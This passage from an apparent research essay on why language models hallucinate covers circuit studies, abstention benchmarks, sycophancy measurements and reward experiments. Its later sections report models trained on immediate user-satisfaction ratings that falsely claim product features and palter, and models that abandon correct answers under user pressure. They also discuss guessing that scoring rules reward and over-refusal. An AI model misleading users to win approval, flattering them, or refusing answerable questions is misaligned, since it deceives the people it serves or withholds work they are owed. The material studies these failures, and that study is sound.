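The researchers then identified the components that most affect Δ, typically about 5% of the model. Components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that favour declining, which are often too weak to reverse the result. The researchers call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge, a description close to the malfunction reading.

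However, strengthening the declining components didn't repair the fault. At moderate strengths, it cut unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised unwarranted refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%, which looks like moving the cut-off for answering.

A small separate network, trained to read each component's contribution, gave better evidence for a malfunction. It chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ did, and cut unwarranted refusals to 12.7%. The components therefore held useful information that the model lost when it added their contributions.

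Removing the components that supposedly favour answering made the models answer more often, which doesn't fit the simple account of strong answering components and weak declining ones. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so "favouring answering" is at best a partial description. Their study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have answers, such as the Karpathy paper case.

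### Familiarity without knowledge

A circuit that responds to familiar names will fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the facts it is asked for, and in small models this happens often. Even the smallest Bielik model could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones. But under a strict judge, the largest model answered correctly in all five attempts for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. Brzezinka notes that small models often got the person right but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict judge also failed some answers only because they were cut short. A more lenient judge passed 6 athletes for the smallest model and 33 for the largest, still a large difference between models that recognise the names about equally well.

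Whether a model declines to answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports a test of four models on questions about invented entities, which the models should always have declined to answer. They were more likely to make something up when a linear rule could convert the representation of a subject into the answer. Across 15 kinds of fact, the correlation between linearity and made-up answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. The proposed explanation is that such a rule gives the model an answer for any name, whereas other facts depend more on information about the particular subject. If so, an unfamiliar name alone isn't enough to trigger a refusal.

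Larger and more recent models also make errors that a check for familiarity couldn't catch. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one fact, and asked models to choose between the two. In the paper's example, the description fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 23.9% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it correctly answered separate questions about both relevant facts.

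With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and 13.5% of the time otherwise, so a simple preference for the more famous name doesn't explain these errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models follow strong associations between particular people and facts, but they tested only behaviour and can't say what happened inside the models. Their format also required a choice, so a working refusal circuit would not have helped. Giving the models both scientists' profiles nearly eliminated the errors.

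### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with false answers in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining. They measured each neuron's contribution while the model was producing the answer itself. They trained a classifier that could use only a few neurons, and kept those whose activity predicted a false answer.

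The classifiers needed very few neurons, from about 1 to 35 in every 100,000. On new trivia questions, classifiers using these "H-neurons" were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They usually worked on questions about invented things as well, but with Llama-3.1-8B their accuracy on those questions was only 43%, worse than with random neurons.

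The researchers next multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up correct answers when a user objected, and carry out harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, the neurons are functioning normally when a model hallucinates, because their function isn't to track truth.

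The same classifiers also predicted hallucinations in the pretrained versions of all six models. In most of the models, post-training had changed these neurons less than others. The study presents this as evidence that hallucination comes from next-token prediction. But Ferrando's features for known and unknown entities also come from pretraining, and they help a model recall facts and decline questions. Finding a mechanism in the pretrained model therefore doesn't show that the mechanism is indifferent to truth.

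The early origin also makes "compliance" harder to interpret, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to serve a user. The neurons may instead make a model rely more on what the prompt presupposes, which would also lead it to accept false premises and misleading passages. This tendency would still be unrelated to truth, but it could not have begun with rewards for pleasing people.

A partial replication raises doubts about how much these neurons affect a model's answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with four billion parameters. Two to nine neurons out of 348,160 were enough to predict false answers better than chance, but switching them off changed accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in the other.

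Accuracy fell in both cases, but removing a cause of false answers should raise it. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron their classifier used, including any associated with correct answers. They also counted refusals as errors. They take the result as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but it doesn't show that the neurons cause hallucinations.

The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Of the 22 selected in one model across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method left out, and none was selected for all three sets. The method seems to pick a few representatives from a larger pattern of activity.

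Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, argue that hallucination has no single mechanism. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject used for training and only 0.563 on other subjects. But their subjects included moral judgement, the tone of financial news and faults in computer code, where a wrong answer needn't be an invented fact. Cavus's classifiers, which were tested across sets of factual questions, transferred better, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. Vaddi and Vaddi's result is therefore stronger evidence against a universal signature of error than against a shared mechanism for inventing facts.

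### A fault or a working part?

The malfunction reading fits the Karpathy case well if the refusal circuit's function is to stop Claude from answering when it lacks the information. Post-training probably strengthened the circuit because it had that effect. On Wright's theory, this would be the circuit's function, and it failed to perform it when Claude answered with an invented paper.

A defender of the indifference reading can say instead that the circuit worked as trained, since it responds to familiar names and Karpathy's name is familiar. This is the same dispute as the one about the frog and the pellet. Familiarity was probably a good enough guide on the questions developers used in training, and nothing forced the circuit to track anything more specific.

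The two descriptions imply different things about what else is inside the model. If the refusal circuit is faulty, the model should contain a separate signal that the particular fact is missing, and that signal should be failing to reach the circuit. There is some evidence for this. In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. When the model answered instead of declining, the feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. For unanswerable questions, the information that Nguyen's small network recovered is similar evidence.

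Cheang and colleagues found much weaker signals for falsehoods built on strong associations, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. In such cases, a refusal circuit may have little to respond to, even if it is well connected.

Even if the refusal circuit clearly malfunctioned, the invented answer would still come from a process that is working normally. On the Batkin question, Lindsey and colleagues found that features related to sport were already pushing Claude to name one, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. We would expect next-token training to produce this push toward a guess, and the user sees the guess when the refusal fails.

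## What models do when they do not know

Circuit studies can show how a refusal fails, but they cover too few questions to show how often it fails. Researchers measure that by giving a model thousands of questions and counting its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If falsehoods are local malfunctions, a model should mostly abstain when it doesn't know the answer, whereas if they are symptoms of a truth-indifferent objective, it should answer as fluently as ever unless training rewarded it for abstaining.

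### Why one number isn't enough

Suppose three models have learned the same facts and take the same 100-question test. On 20 questions, each model has full confidence in its answers, and all of them are right. On another 20, it has partial confidence, and its best guess is right half the time. On the other 60, it has almost no relevant information, and a guess is right one time in twenty. The guesser answers every question. The abstainer answers the 40 questions in the first two groups and outputs "I don't know" for the rest. The refuser outputs "I don't know" for all 100.

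| | Guesser | Abstainer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong | 67 | 10 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −34 | 20 | 0 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −168 | 0 | 0 |

The guesser has the highest accuracy, but it gives 57 extra wrong answers to get three extra right ones. The refuser has the lowest error rate and is useless. The share of given answers that are right is also an inadequate measure, since a model could reach 100% by answering only the easiest question on the test.

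If an error loses three points, the abstainer should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. It should therefore also abstain when it has only a hunch, which would raise its score from 0 to 20. A model that handles uncertainty well has to abstain more often when the penalty for errors is higher.

### Selective abstention on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. One asks in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. Developers often quote only the accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues say is not what the test's creators intended.

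In OpenAI's 2025 figures, o4-mini looks much like the guesser and gpt-5-thinking-mini much like the abstainer. Kalai and colleagues, who call the newer model GPT-5-mini, tested both again. They also ran a version in which they told the model to make its best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
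| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini had been less accurate because it declined to answer so often. When both models were instructed to guess, it was slightly more accurate than the other model.

These figures also show that GPT-5-mini wasn't abstaining at random. With the question alone, it answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7%, but its overall accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. OpenAI may have taught the model a new habit of abstaining, but the habit depends on something correlated with being right, possibly a fairly crude signal such as how obscure the question looks.

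GPT-5-mini was wrong more often than right even on the questions it answered. With a one-point penalty for each error, it would have scored −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher than both.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues' open rubric states the error penalty in the question, so researchers can use it to test whether a model changes its behaviour as the penalty changes. If an error loses L points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L).

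An examiner can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. A model with probability q of being right then scores q points on average by answering and t by abstaining, so it should answer when q is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their prompts because they thought the incentive was easier to understand. A small trial with penalties for wrong answers instead of credit for abstaining gave similar results.

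In February 2026 the study tested four frontier models from late 2025 or earlier on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The paper lists the models as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the study's code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

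With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. They could simply have been following the instruction, since a model with no information about its own reliability could respond to a higher threshold by withholding more answers at random.

The scores help to rule this out. The table gives right answers minus wrong ones as a fraction of all questions, which is the score when each error loses one point.

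| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Abstaining at random would have moved these scores toward zero, because it removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. All four scores rose instead, so the extra abstentions must have mainly replaced wrong answers. The models had some access to their own uncertainty, and a sentence about scoring was enough to make them act on it more often.

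With no rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and answered 37% of the full set correctly. When told to guess, it answered 46% correctly. It could therefore answer some of the questions it had declined, but it was right about those much less often than about the ones it had answered freely.

### Worse than never answering

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

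This failure is more serious than it may seem. With a penalty of 3, a score is negative only if fewer than 75% of the given answers are right, and the prompt made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. If a model had judged its chances correctly and followed the rule, every answer it gave would have had a better than 75% chance of being right, including the doubtful ones. Instead, fewer than 75% of the given answers were right, and with a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were.

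This result is hard to reconcile with the malfunction reading, which treats confident falsehoods as exceptions. It held for models from four companies, over thousands of questions, even with the scoring rules stated in the prompt. A defender could say that the malfunction is in the models' confidence, because RLHF can exaggerate it without destroying the information it carries, as Kadavath and colleagues' temperature experiment suggested.

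A defender of the indifference reading would ask why models are overconfident. Kalai and colleagues think that tests with no credit for abstaining leave models "always in exam mode". On that view, models are overconfident because they have adapted to the scoring, and one sentence in a prompt can only partly undo this.

The negative scores could also come from a more ordinary failure, in which models estimate their chances of being right well but don't apply the threshold. One could test this by asking for a confidence percentage with each answer and having software release only the answers that meet the threshold. If the scores rose above zero, the models' main problem would be acting on their confidence rather than estimating it.

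Open rubrics are also artificial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, since users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be before it answers. The three-way marking has no separate category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1837", which may be what a user wants from a model that is 60% sure.

### Asking twice

Kalai and colleagues combined the rubrics with a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise "I don't know".

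The next table shows the effect of this when the prompt contained only the question. The error rates were calculated from the published scores, and all figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

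For GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors but cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who compared versions of a model by accuracy alone would reject the check. With the penalty stated, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty level. When errors carried no penalty, abstaining had no benefit, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

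For two of the four models, the check, which compares two answers, was a better guide to when to abstain than the model's own decision after reading the rubric. With a penalty of one point, telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, while running the check without mentioning any penalty raised it to 0.28. Gemini 3 Pro also gained more from the check than from the rubric. The other two models gained about the same from each.

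This fits the malfunction reading in one respect, because information about reliability existed but the model did not use it. But the check, like semantic entropy, misses myths that the model repeats every time.

### Questions that have no answer

All the SimpleQA questions have answers, so a model that knew enough would never need to abstain. Even a perfectly informed speaker couldn't give a definite answer to some other questions. Kalai and colleagues quote one from a test of social bias, in which a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing. A model asked who probably planted the bomb should reply that it can't tell.

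*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 datasets of questions that call for this kind of reply. Some questions have answers that nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary detail, assume something false, depend on subjective interpretation or rely on outdated information. The researchers tested 20 frontier models in the first half of 2025 and concluded that making models larger helped very little.

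Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. It reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers explicitly use for this training. A plausible explanation is that automatic rewards depend on checking a final answer. If every training problem has a solution, a model is never rewarded for pointing out that a problem can't be solved.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues' small network recovered information that the models had not used in their own decisions. The malfunction reading predicts both the signal and the failure to use it, but the indifference reading predicts the likely cause, which is a reward given only for answers.

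Other studies found that reasoning makes models' stated confidence more accurate and helps them recall facts. It can still discourage abstention, because abstaining is a separate ability. A model can accurately put its confidence at 40% and still give the answer.

The effect of reasoning training isn't inevitable, either. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, and it declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions.

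### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Many of the most widely quoted figures on current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI systems. In November 2025, it introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge. An AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources, and people review them. The first version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

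The test's main result is a net score from −100 to 100. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining, so an error costs one point. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It doesn't measure the share of the model's answers that are false.

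In the 100-question example, the guesser has a hallucination rate of 100%, the abstainer 14% (10 out of 70) and the refuser 0%. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong would also have a rate of 100%, although it would rarely mislead anyone.

A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash received a rate of 91% in December 2025, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this didn't mean 91% of its answers were false. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the 32.8% it didn't get right, or about 24% of all questions. It declined 6.6% and gave partly right answers to the remaining 2% or so.

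A low rate can be just as misleading. On a September 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. It must have achieved this by declining, or answering partly right, nearly every time it couldn't give a right answer, rather than by knowing more than the frontier models.

OpenAI notes that it can be easier for a small model to recognize when it doesn't know the answer. For example, a model that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer each one. Knowing more creates more borderline cases, where a model can be confidently wrong.

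The hallucination rate can also rise while a model improves. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in mid-2026, scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% while the net score stayed the same. For every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. These changes balance out if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but they make the model worse for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

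### Abstention in the models of 2026

In the test's first results, which Artificial Analysis (2025) reported on 16 November, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, mainly because its hallucination rate was low, but it scored only slightly above zero. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were next, mainly because they got more questions right.

By September 2026 the leading scores were in the forties, and the companies had reached them in different ways. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June through accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An older model, Opus 4.8, handled 9% of the questions in its place, so the score doesn't describe a single model's behaviour.

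OpenAI's gain came largely from fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Since the rate fell by almost half and applied to fewer failures, Astra must have given at least 44% fewer wrong answers than Sol. Greater reluctance to answer can't be the only change, because it would not have raised accuracy.

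In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which omits questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

We can estimate from these figures how often Carbon and Fable 5.1 were right and wrong, and how they would have scored under harsher penalties.

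| Version 1.1, from October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly right | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score (an error costs 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score if an error cost 3 | about 2 | about 45 |
| Score if an error cost 9 | about −130 | about 17 |

Fable 5.1 would rank well ahead of Carbon on accuracy, either because it has more knowledge or because it withholds fewer correct answers. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who can't check the answers. The lower rows are a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more if a prompt had included the penalty of three or nine points per error.

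Despite its 4%, Gemini 4 Argon has a net score no higher than 46, so it got fewer than half of the questions right. It may be a weaker model, or it may be declining questions it could have answered. Telling it to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would show which.

Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in that index, but the combined score can't show how often a model declines to answer or what it does when it doesn't know.

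Gemini 4 Carbon's result changes how to interpret the negative scores from February. When Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time, enough for a positive score even if each error lost nine points. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the earlier models' overconfidence was not an inherent limit of language models. This gives some support to the malfunction reading, because Carbon could not have separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well without a signal that correlates with being right.

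The size and direction of the changes fit the indifference reading better. Google's rate fell from 91% in Gemini 3 Flash to 4% in Gemini 4 Argon in less than a year. OpenAI's rate fell by 41 points from one model to the next, while Anthropic's rose in two successive comparisons, even as its models' knowledge grew. If abstention depended mainly on how much information a model has about the limits of its knowledge, we would expect it to improve fairly steadily as models get better. Abstention seems to depend at least as much on how each company trains its models to use the information they have.

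## Experiments that change what the model is rewarded for

Commercial models differ in size, data and much else, so researchers can better isolate the effect of rewards by training copies of one model with different rewards and counting the falsehoods each copy produces. Some researchers have rewarded models for pleasing users, and others for admitting uncertainty.

### Rewarding satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* tests two small Llama models in an imaginary online shop. A user wants a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but sees only the prices of three options. The chatbot also has a list of each product's features. Across 3,600 scenarios, the researchers listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or left it out. Another language model judged whether each reply claimed that product had the feature.

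The researchers compared each model with a copy trained with RLHF on ratings of how satisfied users were immediately after the conversation. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

| The chatbot's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. The training worked as intended, since more than 80% of replies now got the top satisfaction rating.

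These falsehoods differ from an invented birthday because the chatbot had the relevant information in its prompt. If the list shows 4K and the chatbot claims 8K, the error doesn't come from a fact missing from the model's memory. After RLHF, the model still claimed the feature more often when it was present than when it was absent, so its claims weren't completely independent of the facts.

### The Bullshit Index

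To measure how far a model's claims depend on what it represents as true, *Machine Bullshit* proposes the index

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The belief p is the probability the model gives to a statement when the researchers ask about it in a multiple-choice question. The claim is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it. The correlation is

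r = (average p when asserting − average p when denying) × √(q(1 − q)) / σ

where q is the share of statements the model asserts and σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs.

Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in four statements. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, its average belief is 0.8 in the statements it asserts and 0.2 in those it denies. With q at 0.5 and σ at about 0.316, r is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.316, or 0.95, so the index is 0.05.

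| Claims about the four statements | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Assert, assert, deny, deny | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Deny, deny, assert, assert | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Assert, deny, deny, assert | 0 | 1 |
| Assert, assert, assert, deny | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A consistent liar gets the same low score as an honest speaker, as Frankfurt's account requires, because both keep track of the truth.

In the shopping experiment, RLHF raised the index from 0.38 to 0.67. The models' beliefs seemed to change less than their claims. After training, the models often claimed that a product had a feature even when they gave this a low probability in the multiple-choice question.

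The bottom row of the table shows a weakness in the index. That model asserts exactly the statements it finds most probable, but its index is higher because it needs less confidence to assert something. In the 3,600 scenarios, the share of positive claims rose from about 40% to 83%. If a model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it always asserted the most probable statements, that shift alone would raise the index from 0.15 to 0.36. This is about two-thirds of the rise the researchers measured, though on a different set of scenarios. A model that asserted everything would have no defined index.

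So the higher index may partly reflect a lower cut-off for saying yes, like the misplaced cut-off that made a small Qwen model answer "YES" to every logic question. Users are misled either way, but a developer could correct a cut-off more easily than a model whose claims no longer depended on its beliefs.

The measure of belief is also weak. It comes from the first token of the model's answer to a separate question, and may depend on how that question is worded. *Machine Bullshit* reports indices of 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o on another set of scenarios, but all of these involved products with a known drawback. If every correct answer is the same, beliefs may vary too little for a correlation to be informative. The correlations published alongside these indices also don't match them. For example, a correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52, not 0.95.

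The index also misses paltering, in which a model misleads people by saying things it represents as true. In a separate analysis, paltering became more common after RLHF and nearly twice as harmful to users' purchasing decisions. The counts of paltering rely on an AI judge, and people asked to identify the same kinds of bullshit agreed with one another very little.

The choice of reward matters more than any of these measurement problems. A shopper who rates a conversation before the television arrives can't mark down a false claim about it. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, simulated what happened after the purchase and collected the rating afterwards. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real benefit to users. The benefit rose when the model was trained on the later ratings, and the chatbot acknowledged when a product lacked the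 feature. This model also did better on TruthfulQA, although its training covered only shopping.

Both versions rewarded satisfaction, but only one let the evaluator find out whether the claim was true. This is good evidence that the reward caused the false claims, at least in models of this size. It also shows that rewards for human approval can favour truth when people learn the facts before they rate.

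### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model endorses a user's view even when the view is false. One way to measure this is to challenge a correct answer. The same test could show whether the apology about the time in Tokyo in *The Polite Liar* meant anything. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4–11% of their answers. When the user asserted something false, the models switched from a correct judgement to an incorrect one in 13–27.5% of trials. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the figure was 18%.

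Estimates of sycophancy vary a lot with the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the same bare question flipped 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models. It also notes that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured rate. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found rates at or near zero in some newer models on simple tests of opinion mirroring, retraction and false premises, but it used very few samples and attributes the result to the tests now being too easy.

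A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees isn't always being sycophantic, since the disagreement is some evidence of a mistake. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping only questions that a model answers correctly even when the researchers swap the options. A user's wrong opinion still changed some of these answers, more often when the user repeated it over several rounds.

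The usual explanation is that people reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the early evidence, which includes a finding that human raters are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of RLHF,

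new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, β is 1, and agreement earns one point more than correction. The odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model now agrees 40% of the time. If correction earns one point more, agreement falls to 8%. The change is small when the model almost always gives the same response. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time would rise to just 0.27%, so moderate training of this kind does most harm where the model was already undecided.

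Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers next had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

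So the same reward model can make a system more truthful on one question and less truthful on another. On most of these prompts it favoured the truth, which is more than we would expect if "truth carries no gradient", as *The Polite Liar* puts it. Still, the model was more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether RLHF and similar methods are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models (three to eight billion parameters) after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and in their finished form. The table gives the average for the three models.

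| Type of sycophancy | Pretrained | After example answers | After preferences | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On factual questions, the pretrained models were the most sycophantic, but their scores are less reliable because they also produced many malformed replies. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, in one model's agreement with users' opinions during a final stage of training with automatic rewards.

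This counts against the claim that sycophancy starts with human approval. A model can apparently learn most of it by imitating text, including example answers that validate the user. But preference training may have had an indirect effect, because many of the example answers were written by frontier models that had gone through it. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred answers activated a sycophancy direction more strongly than rejected ones in all three models. The preferences therefore did push the models toward sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues' account predicts, but added little to what was already there.

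Sycophancy therefore fits the broad indifference reading, on which a model adopts whatever its training favours, better than the narrower version that blames RLHF.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reasoning models often train with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Like accuracy scoring on a test, this pays for guesses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as well and subtract a penalty for getting that confidence wrong. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

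R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores −0.81, but the same answer with 10% confidence scores only −0.01.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. Its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The squared term on the right is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being correct. Its average reward is then p². With a 60% chance of being correct, a model averages 0.36 by stating 60% and only 0.20 by stating 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

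The second property isn't automatic. If the reward contained only the confidence penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding a point for correctness removes that incentive here, but it wouldn't if the penalty were logarithmic. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being correct would then earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence would earn 0.

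Damani and colleagues trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. They tested the copies on HotpotQA and on six other question sets, including some on mathematics and obscure facts.

| Test and reward | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | Calibration error |
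|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Other tests, before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Other tests, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Other tests, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR made stated confidence far more informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Instructing the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without such an analysis.

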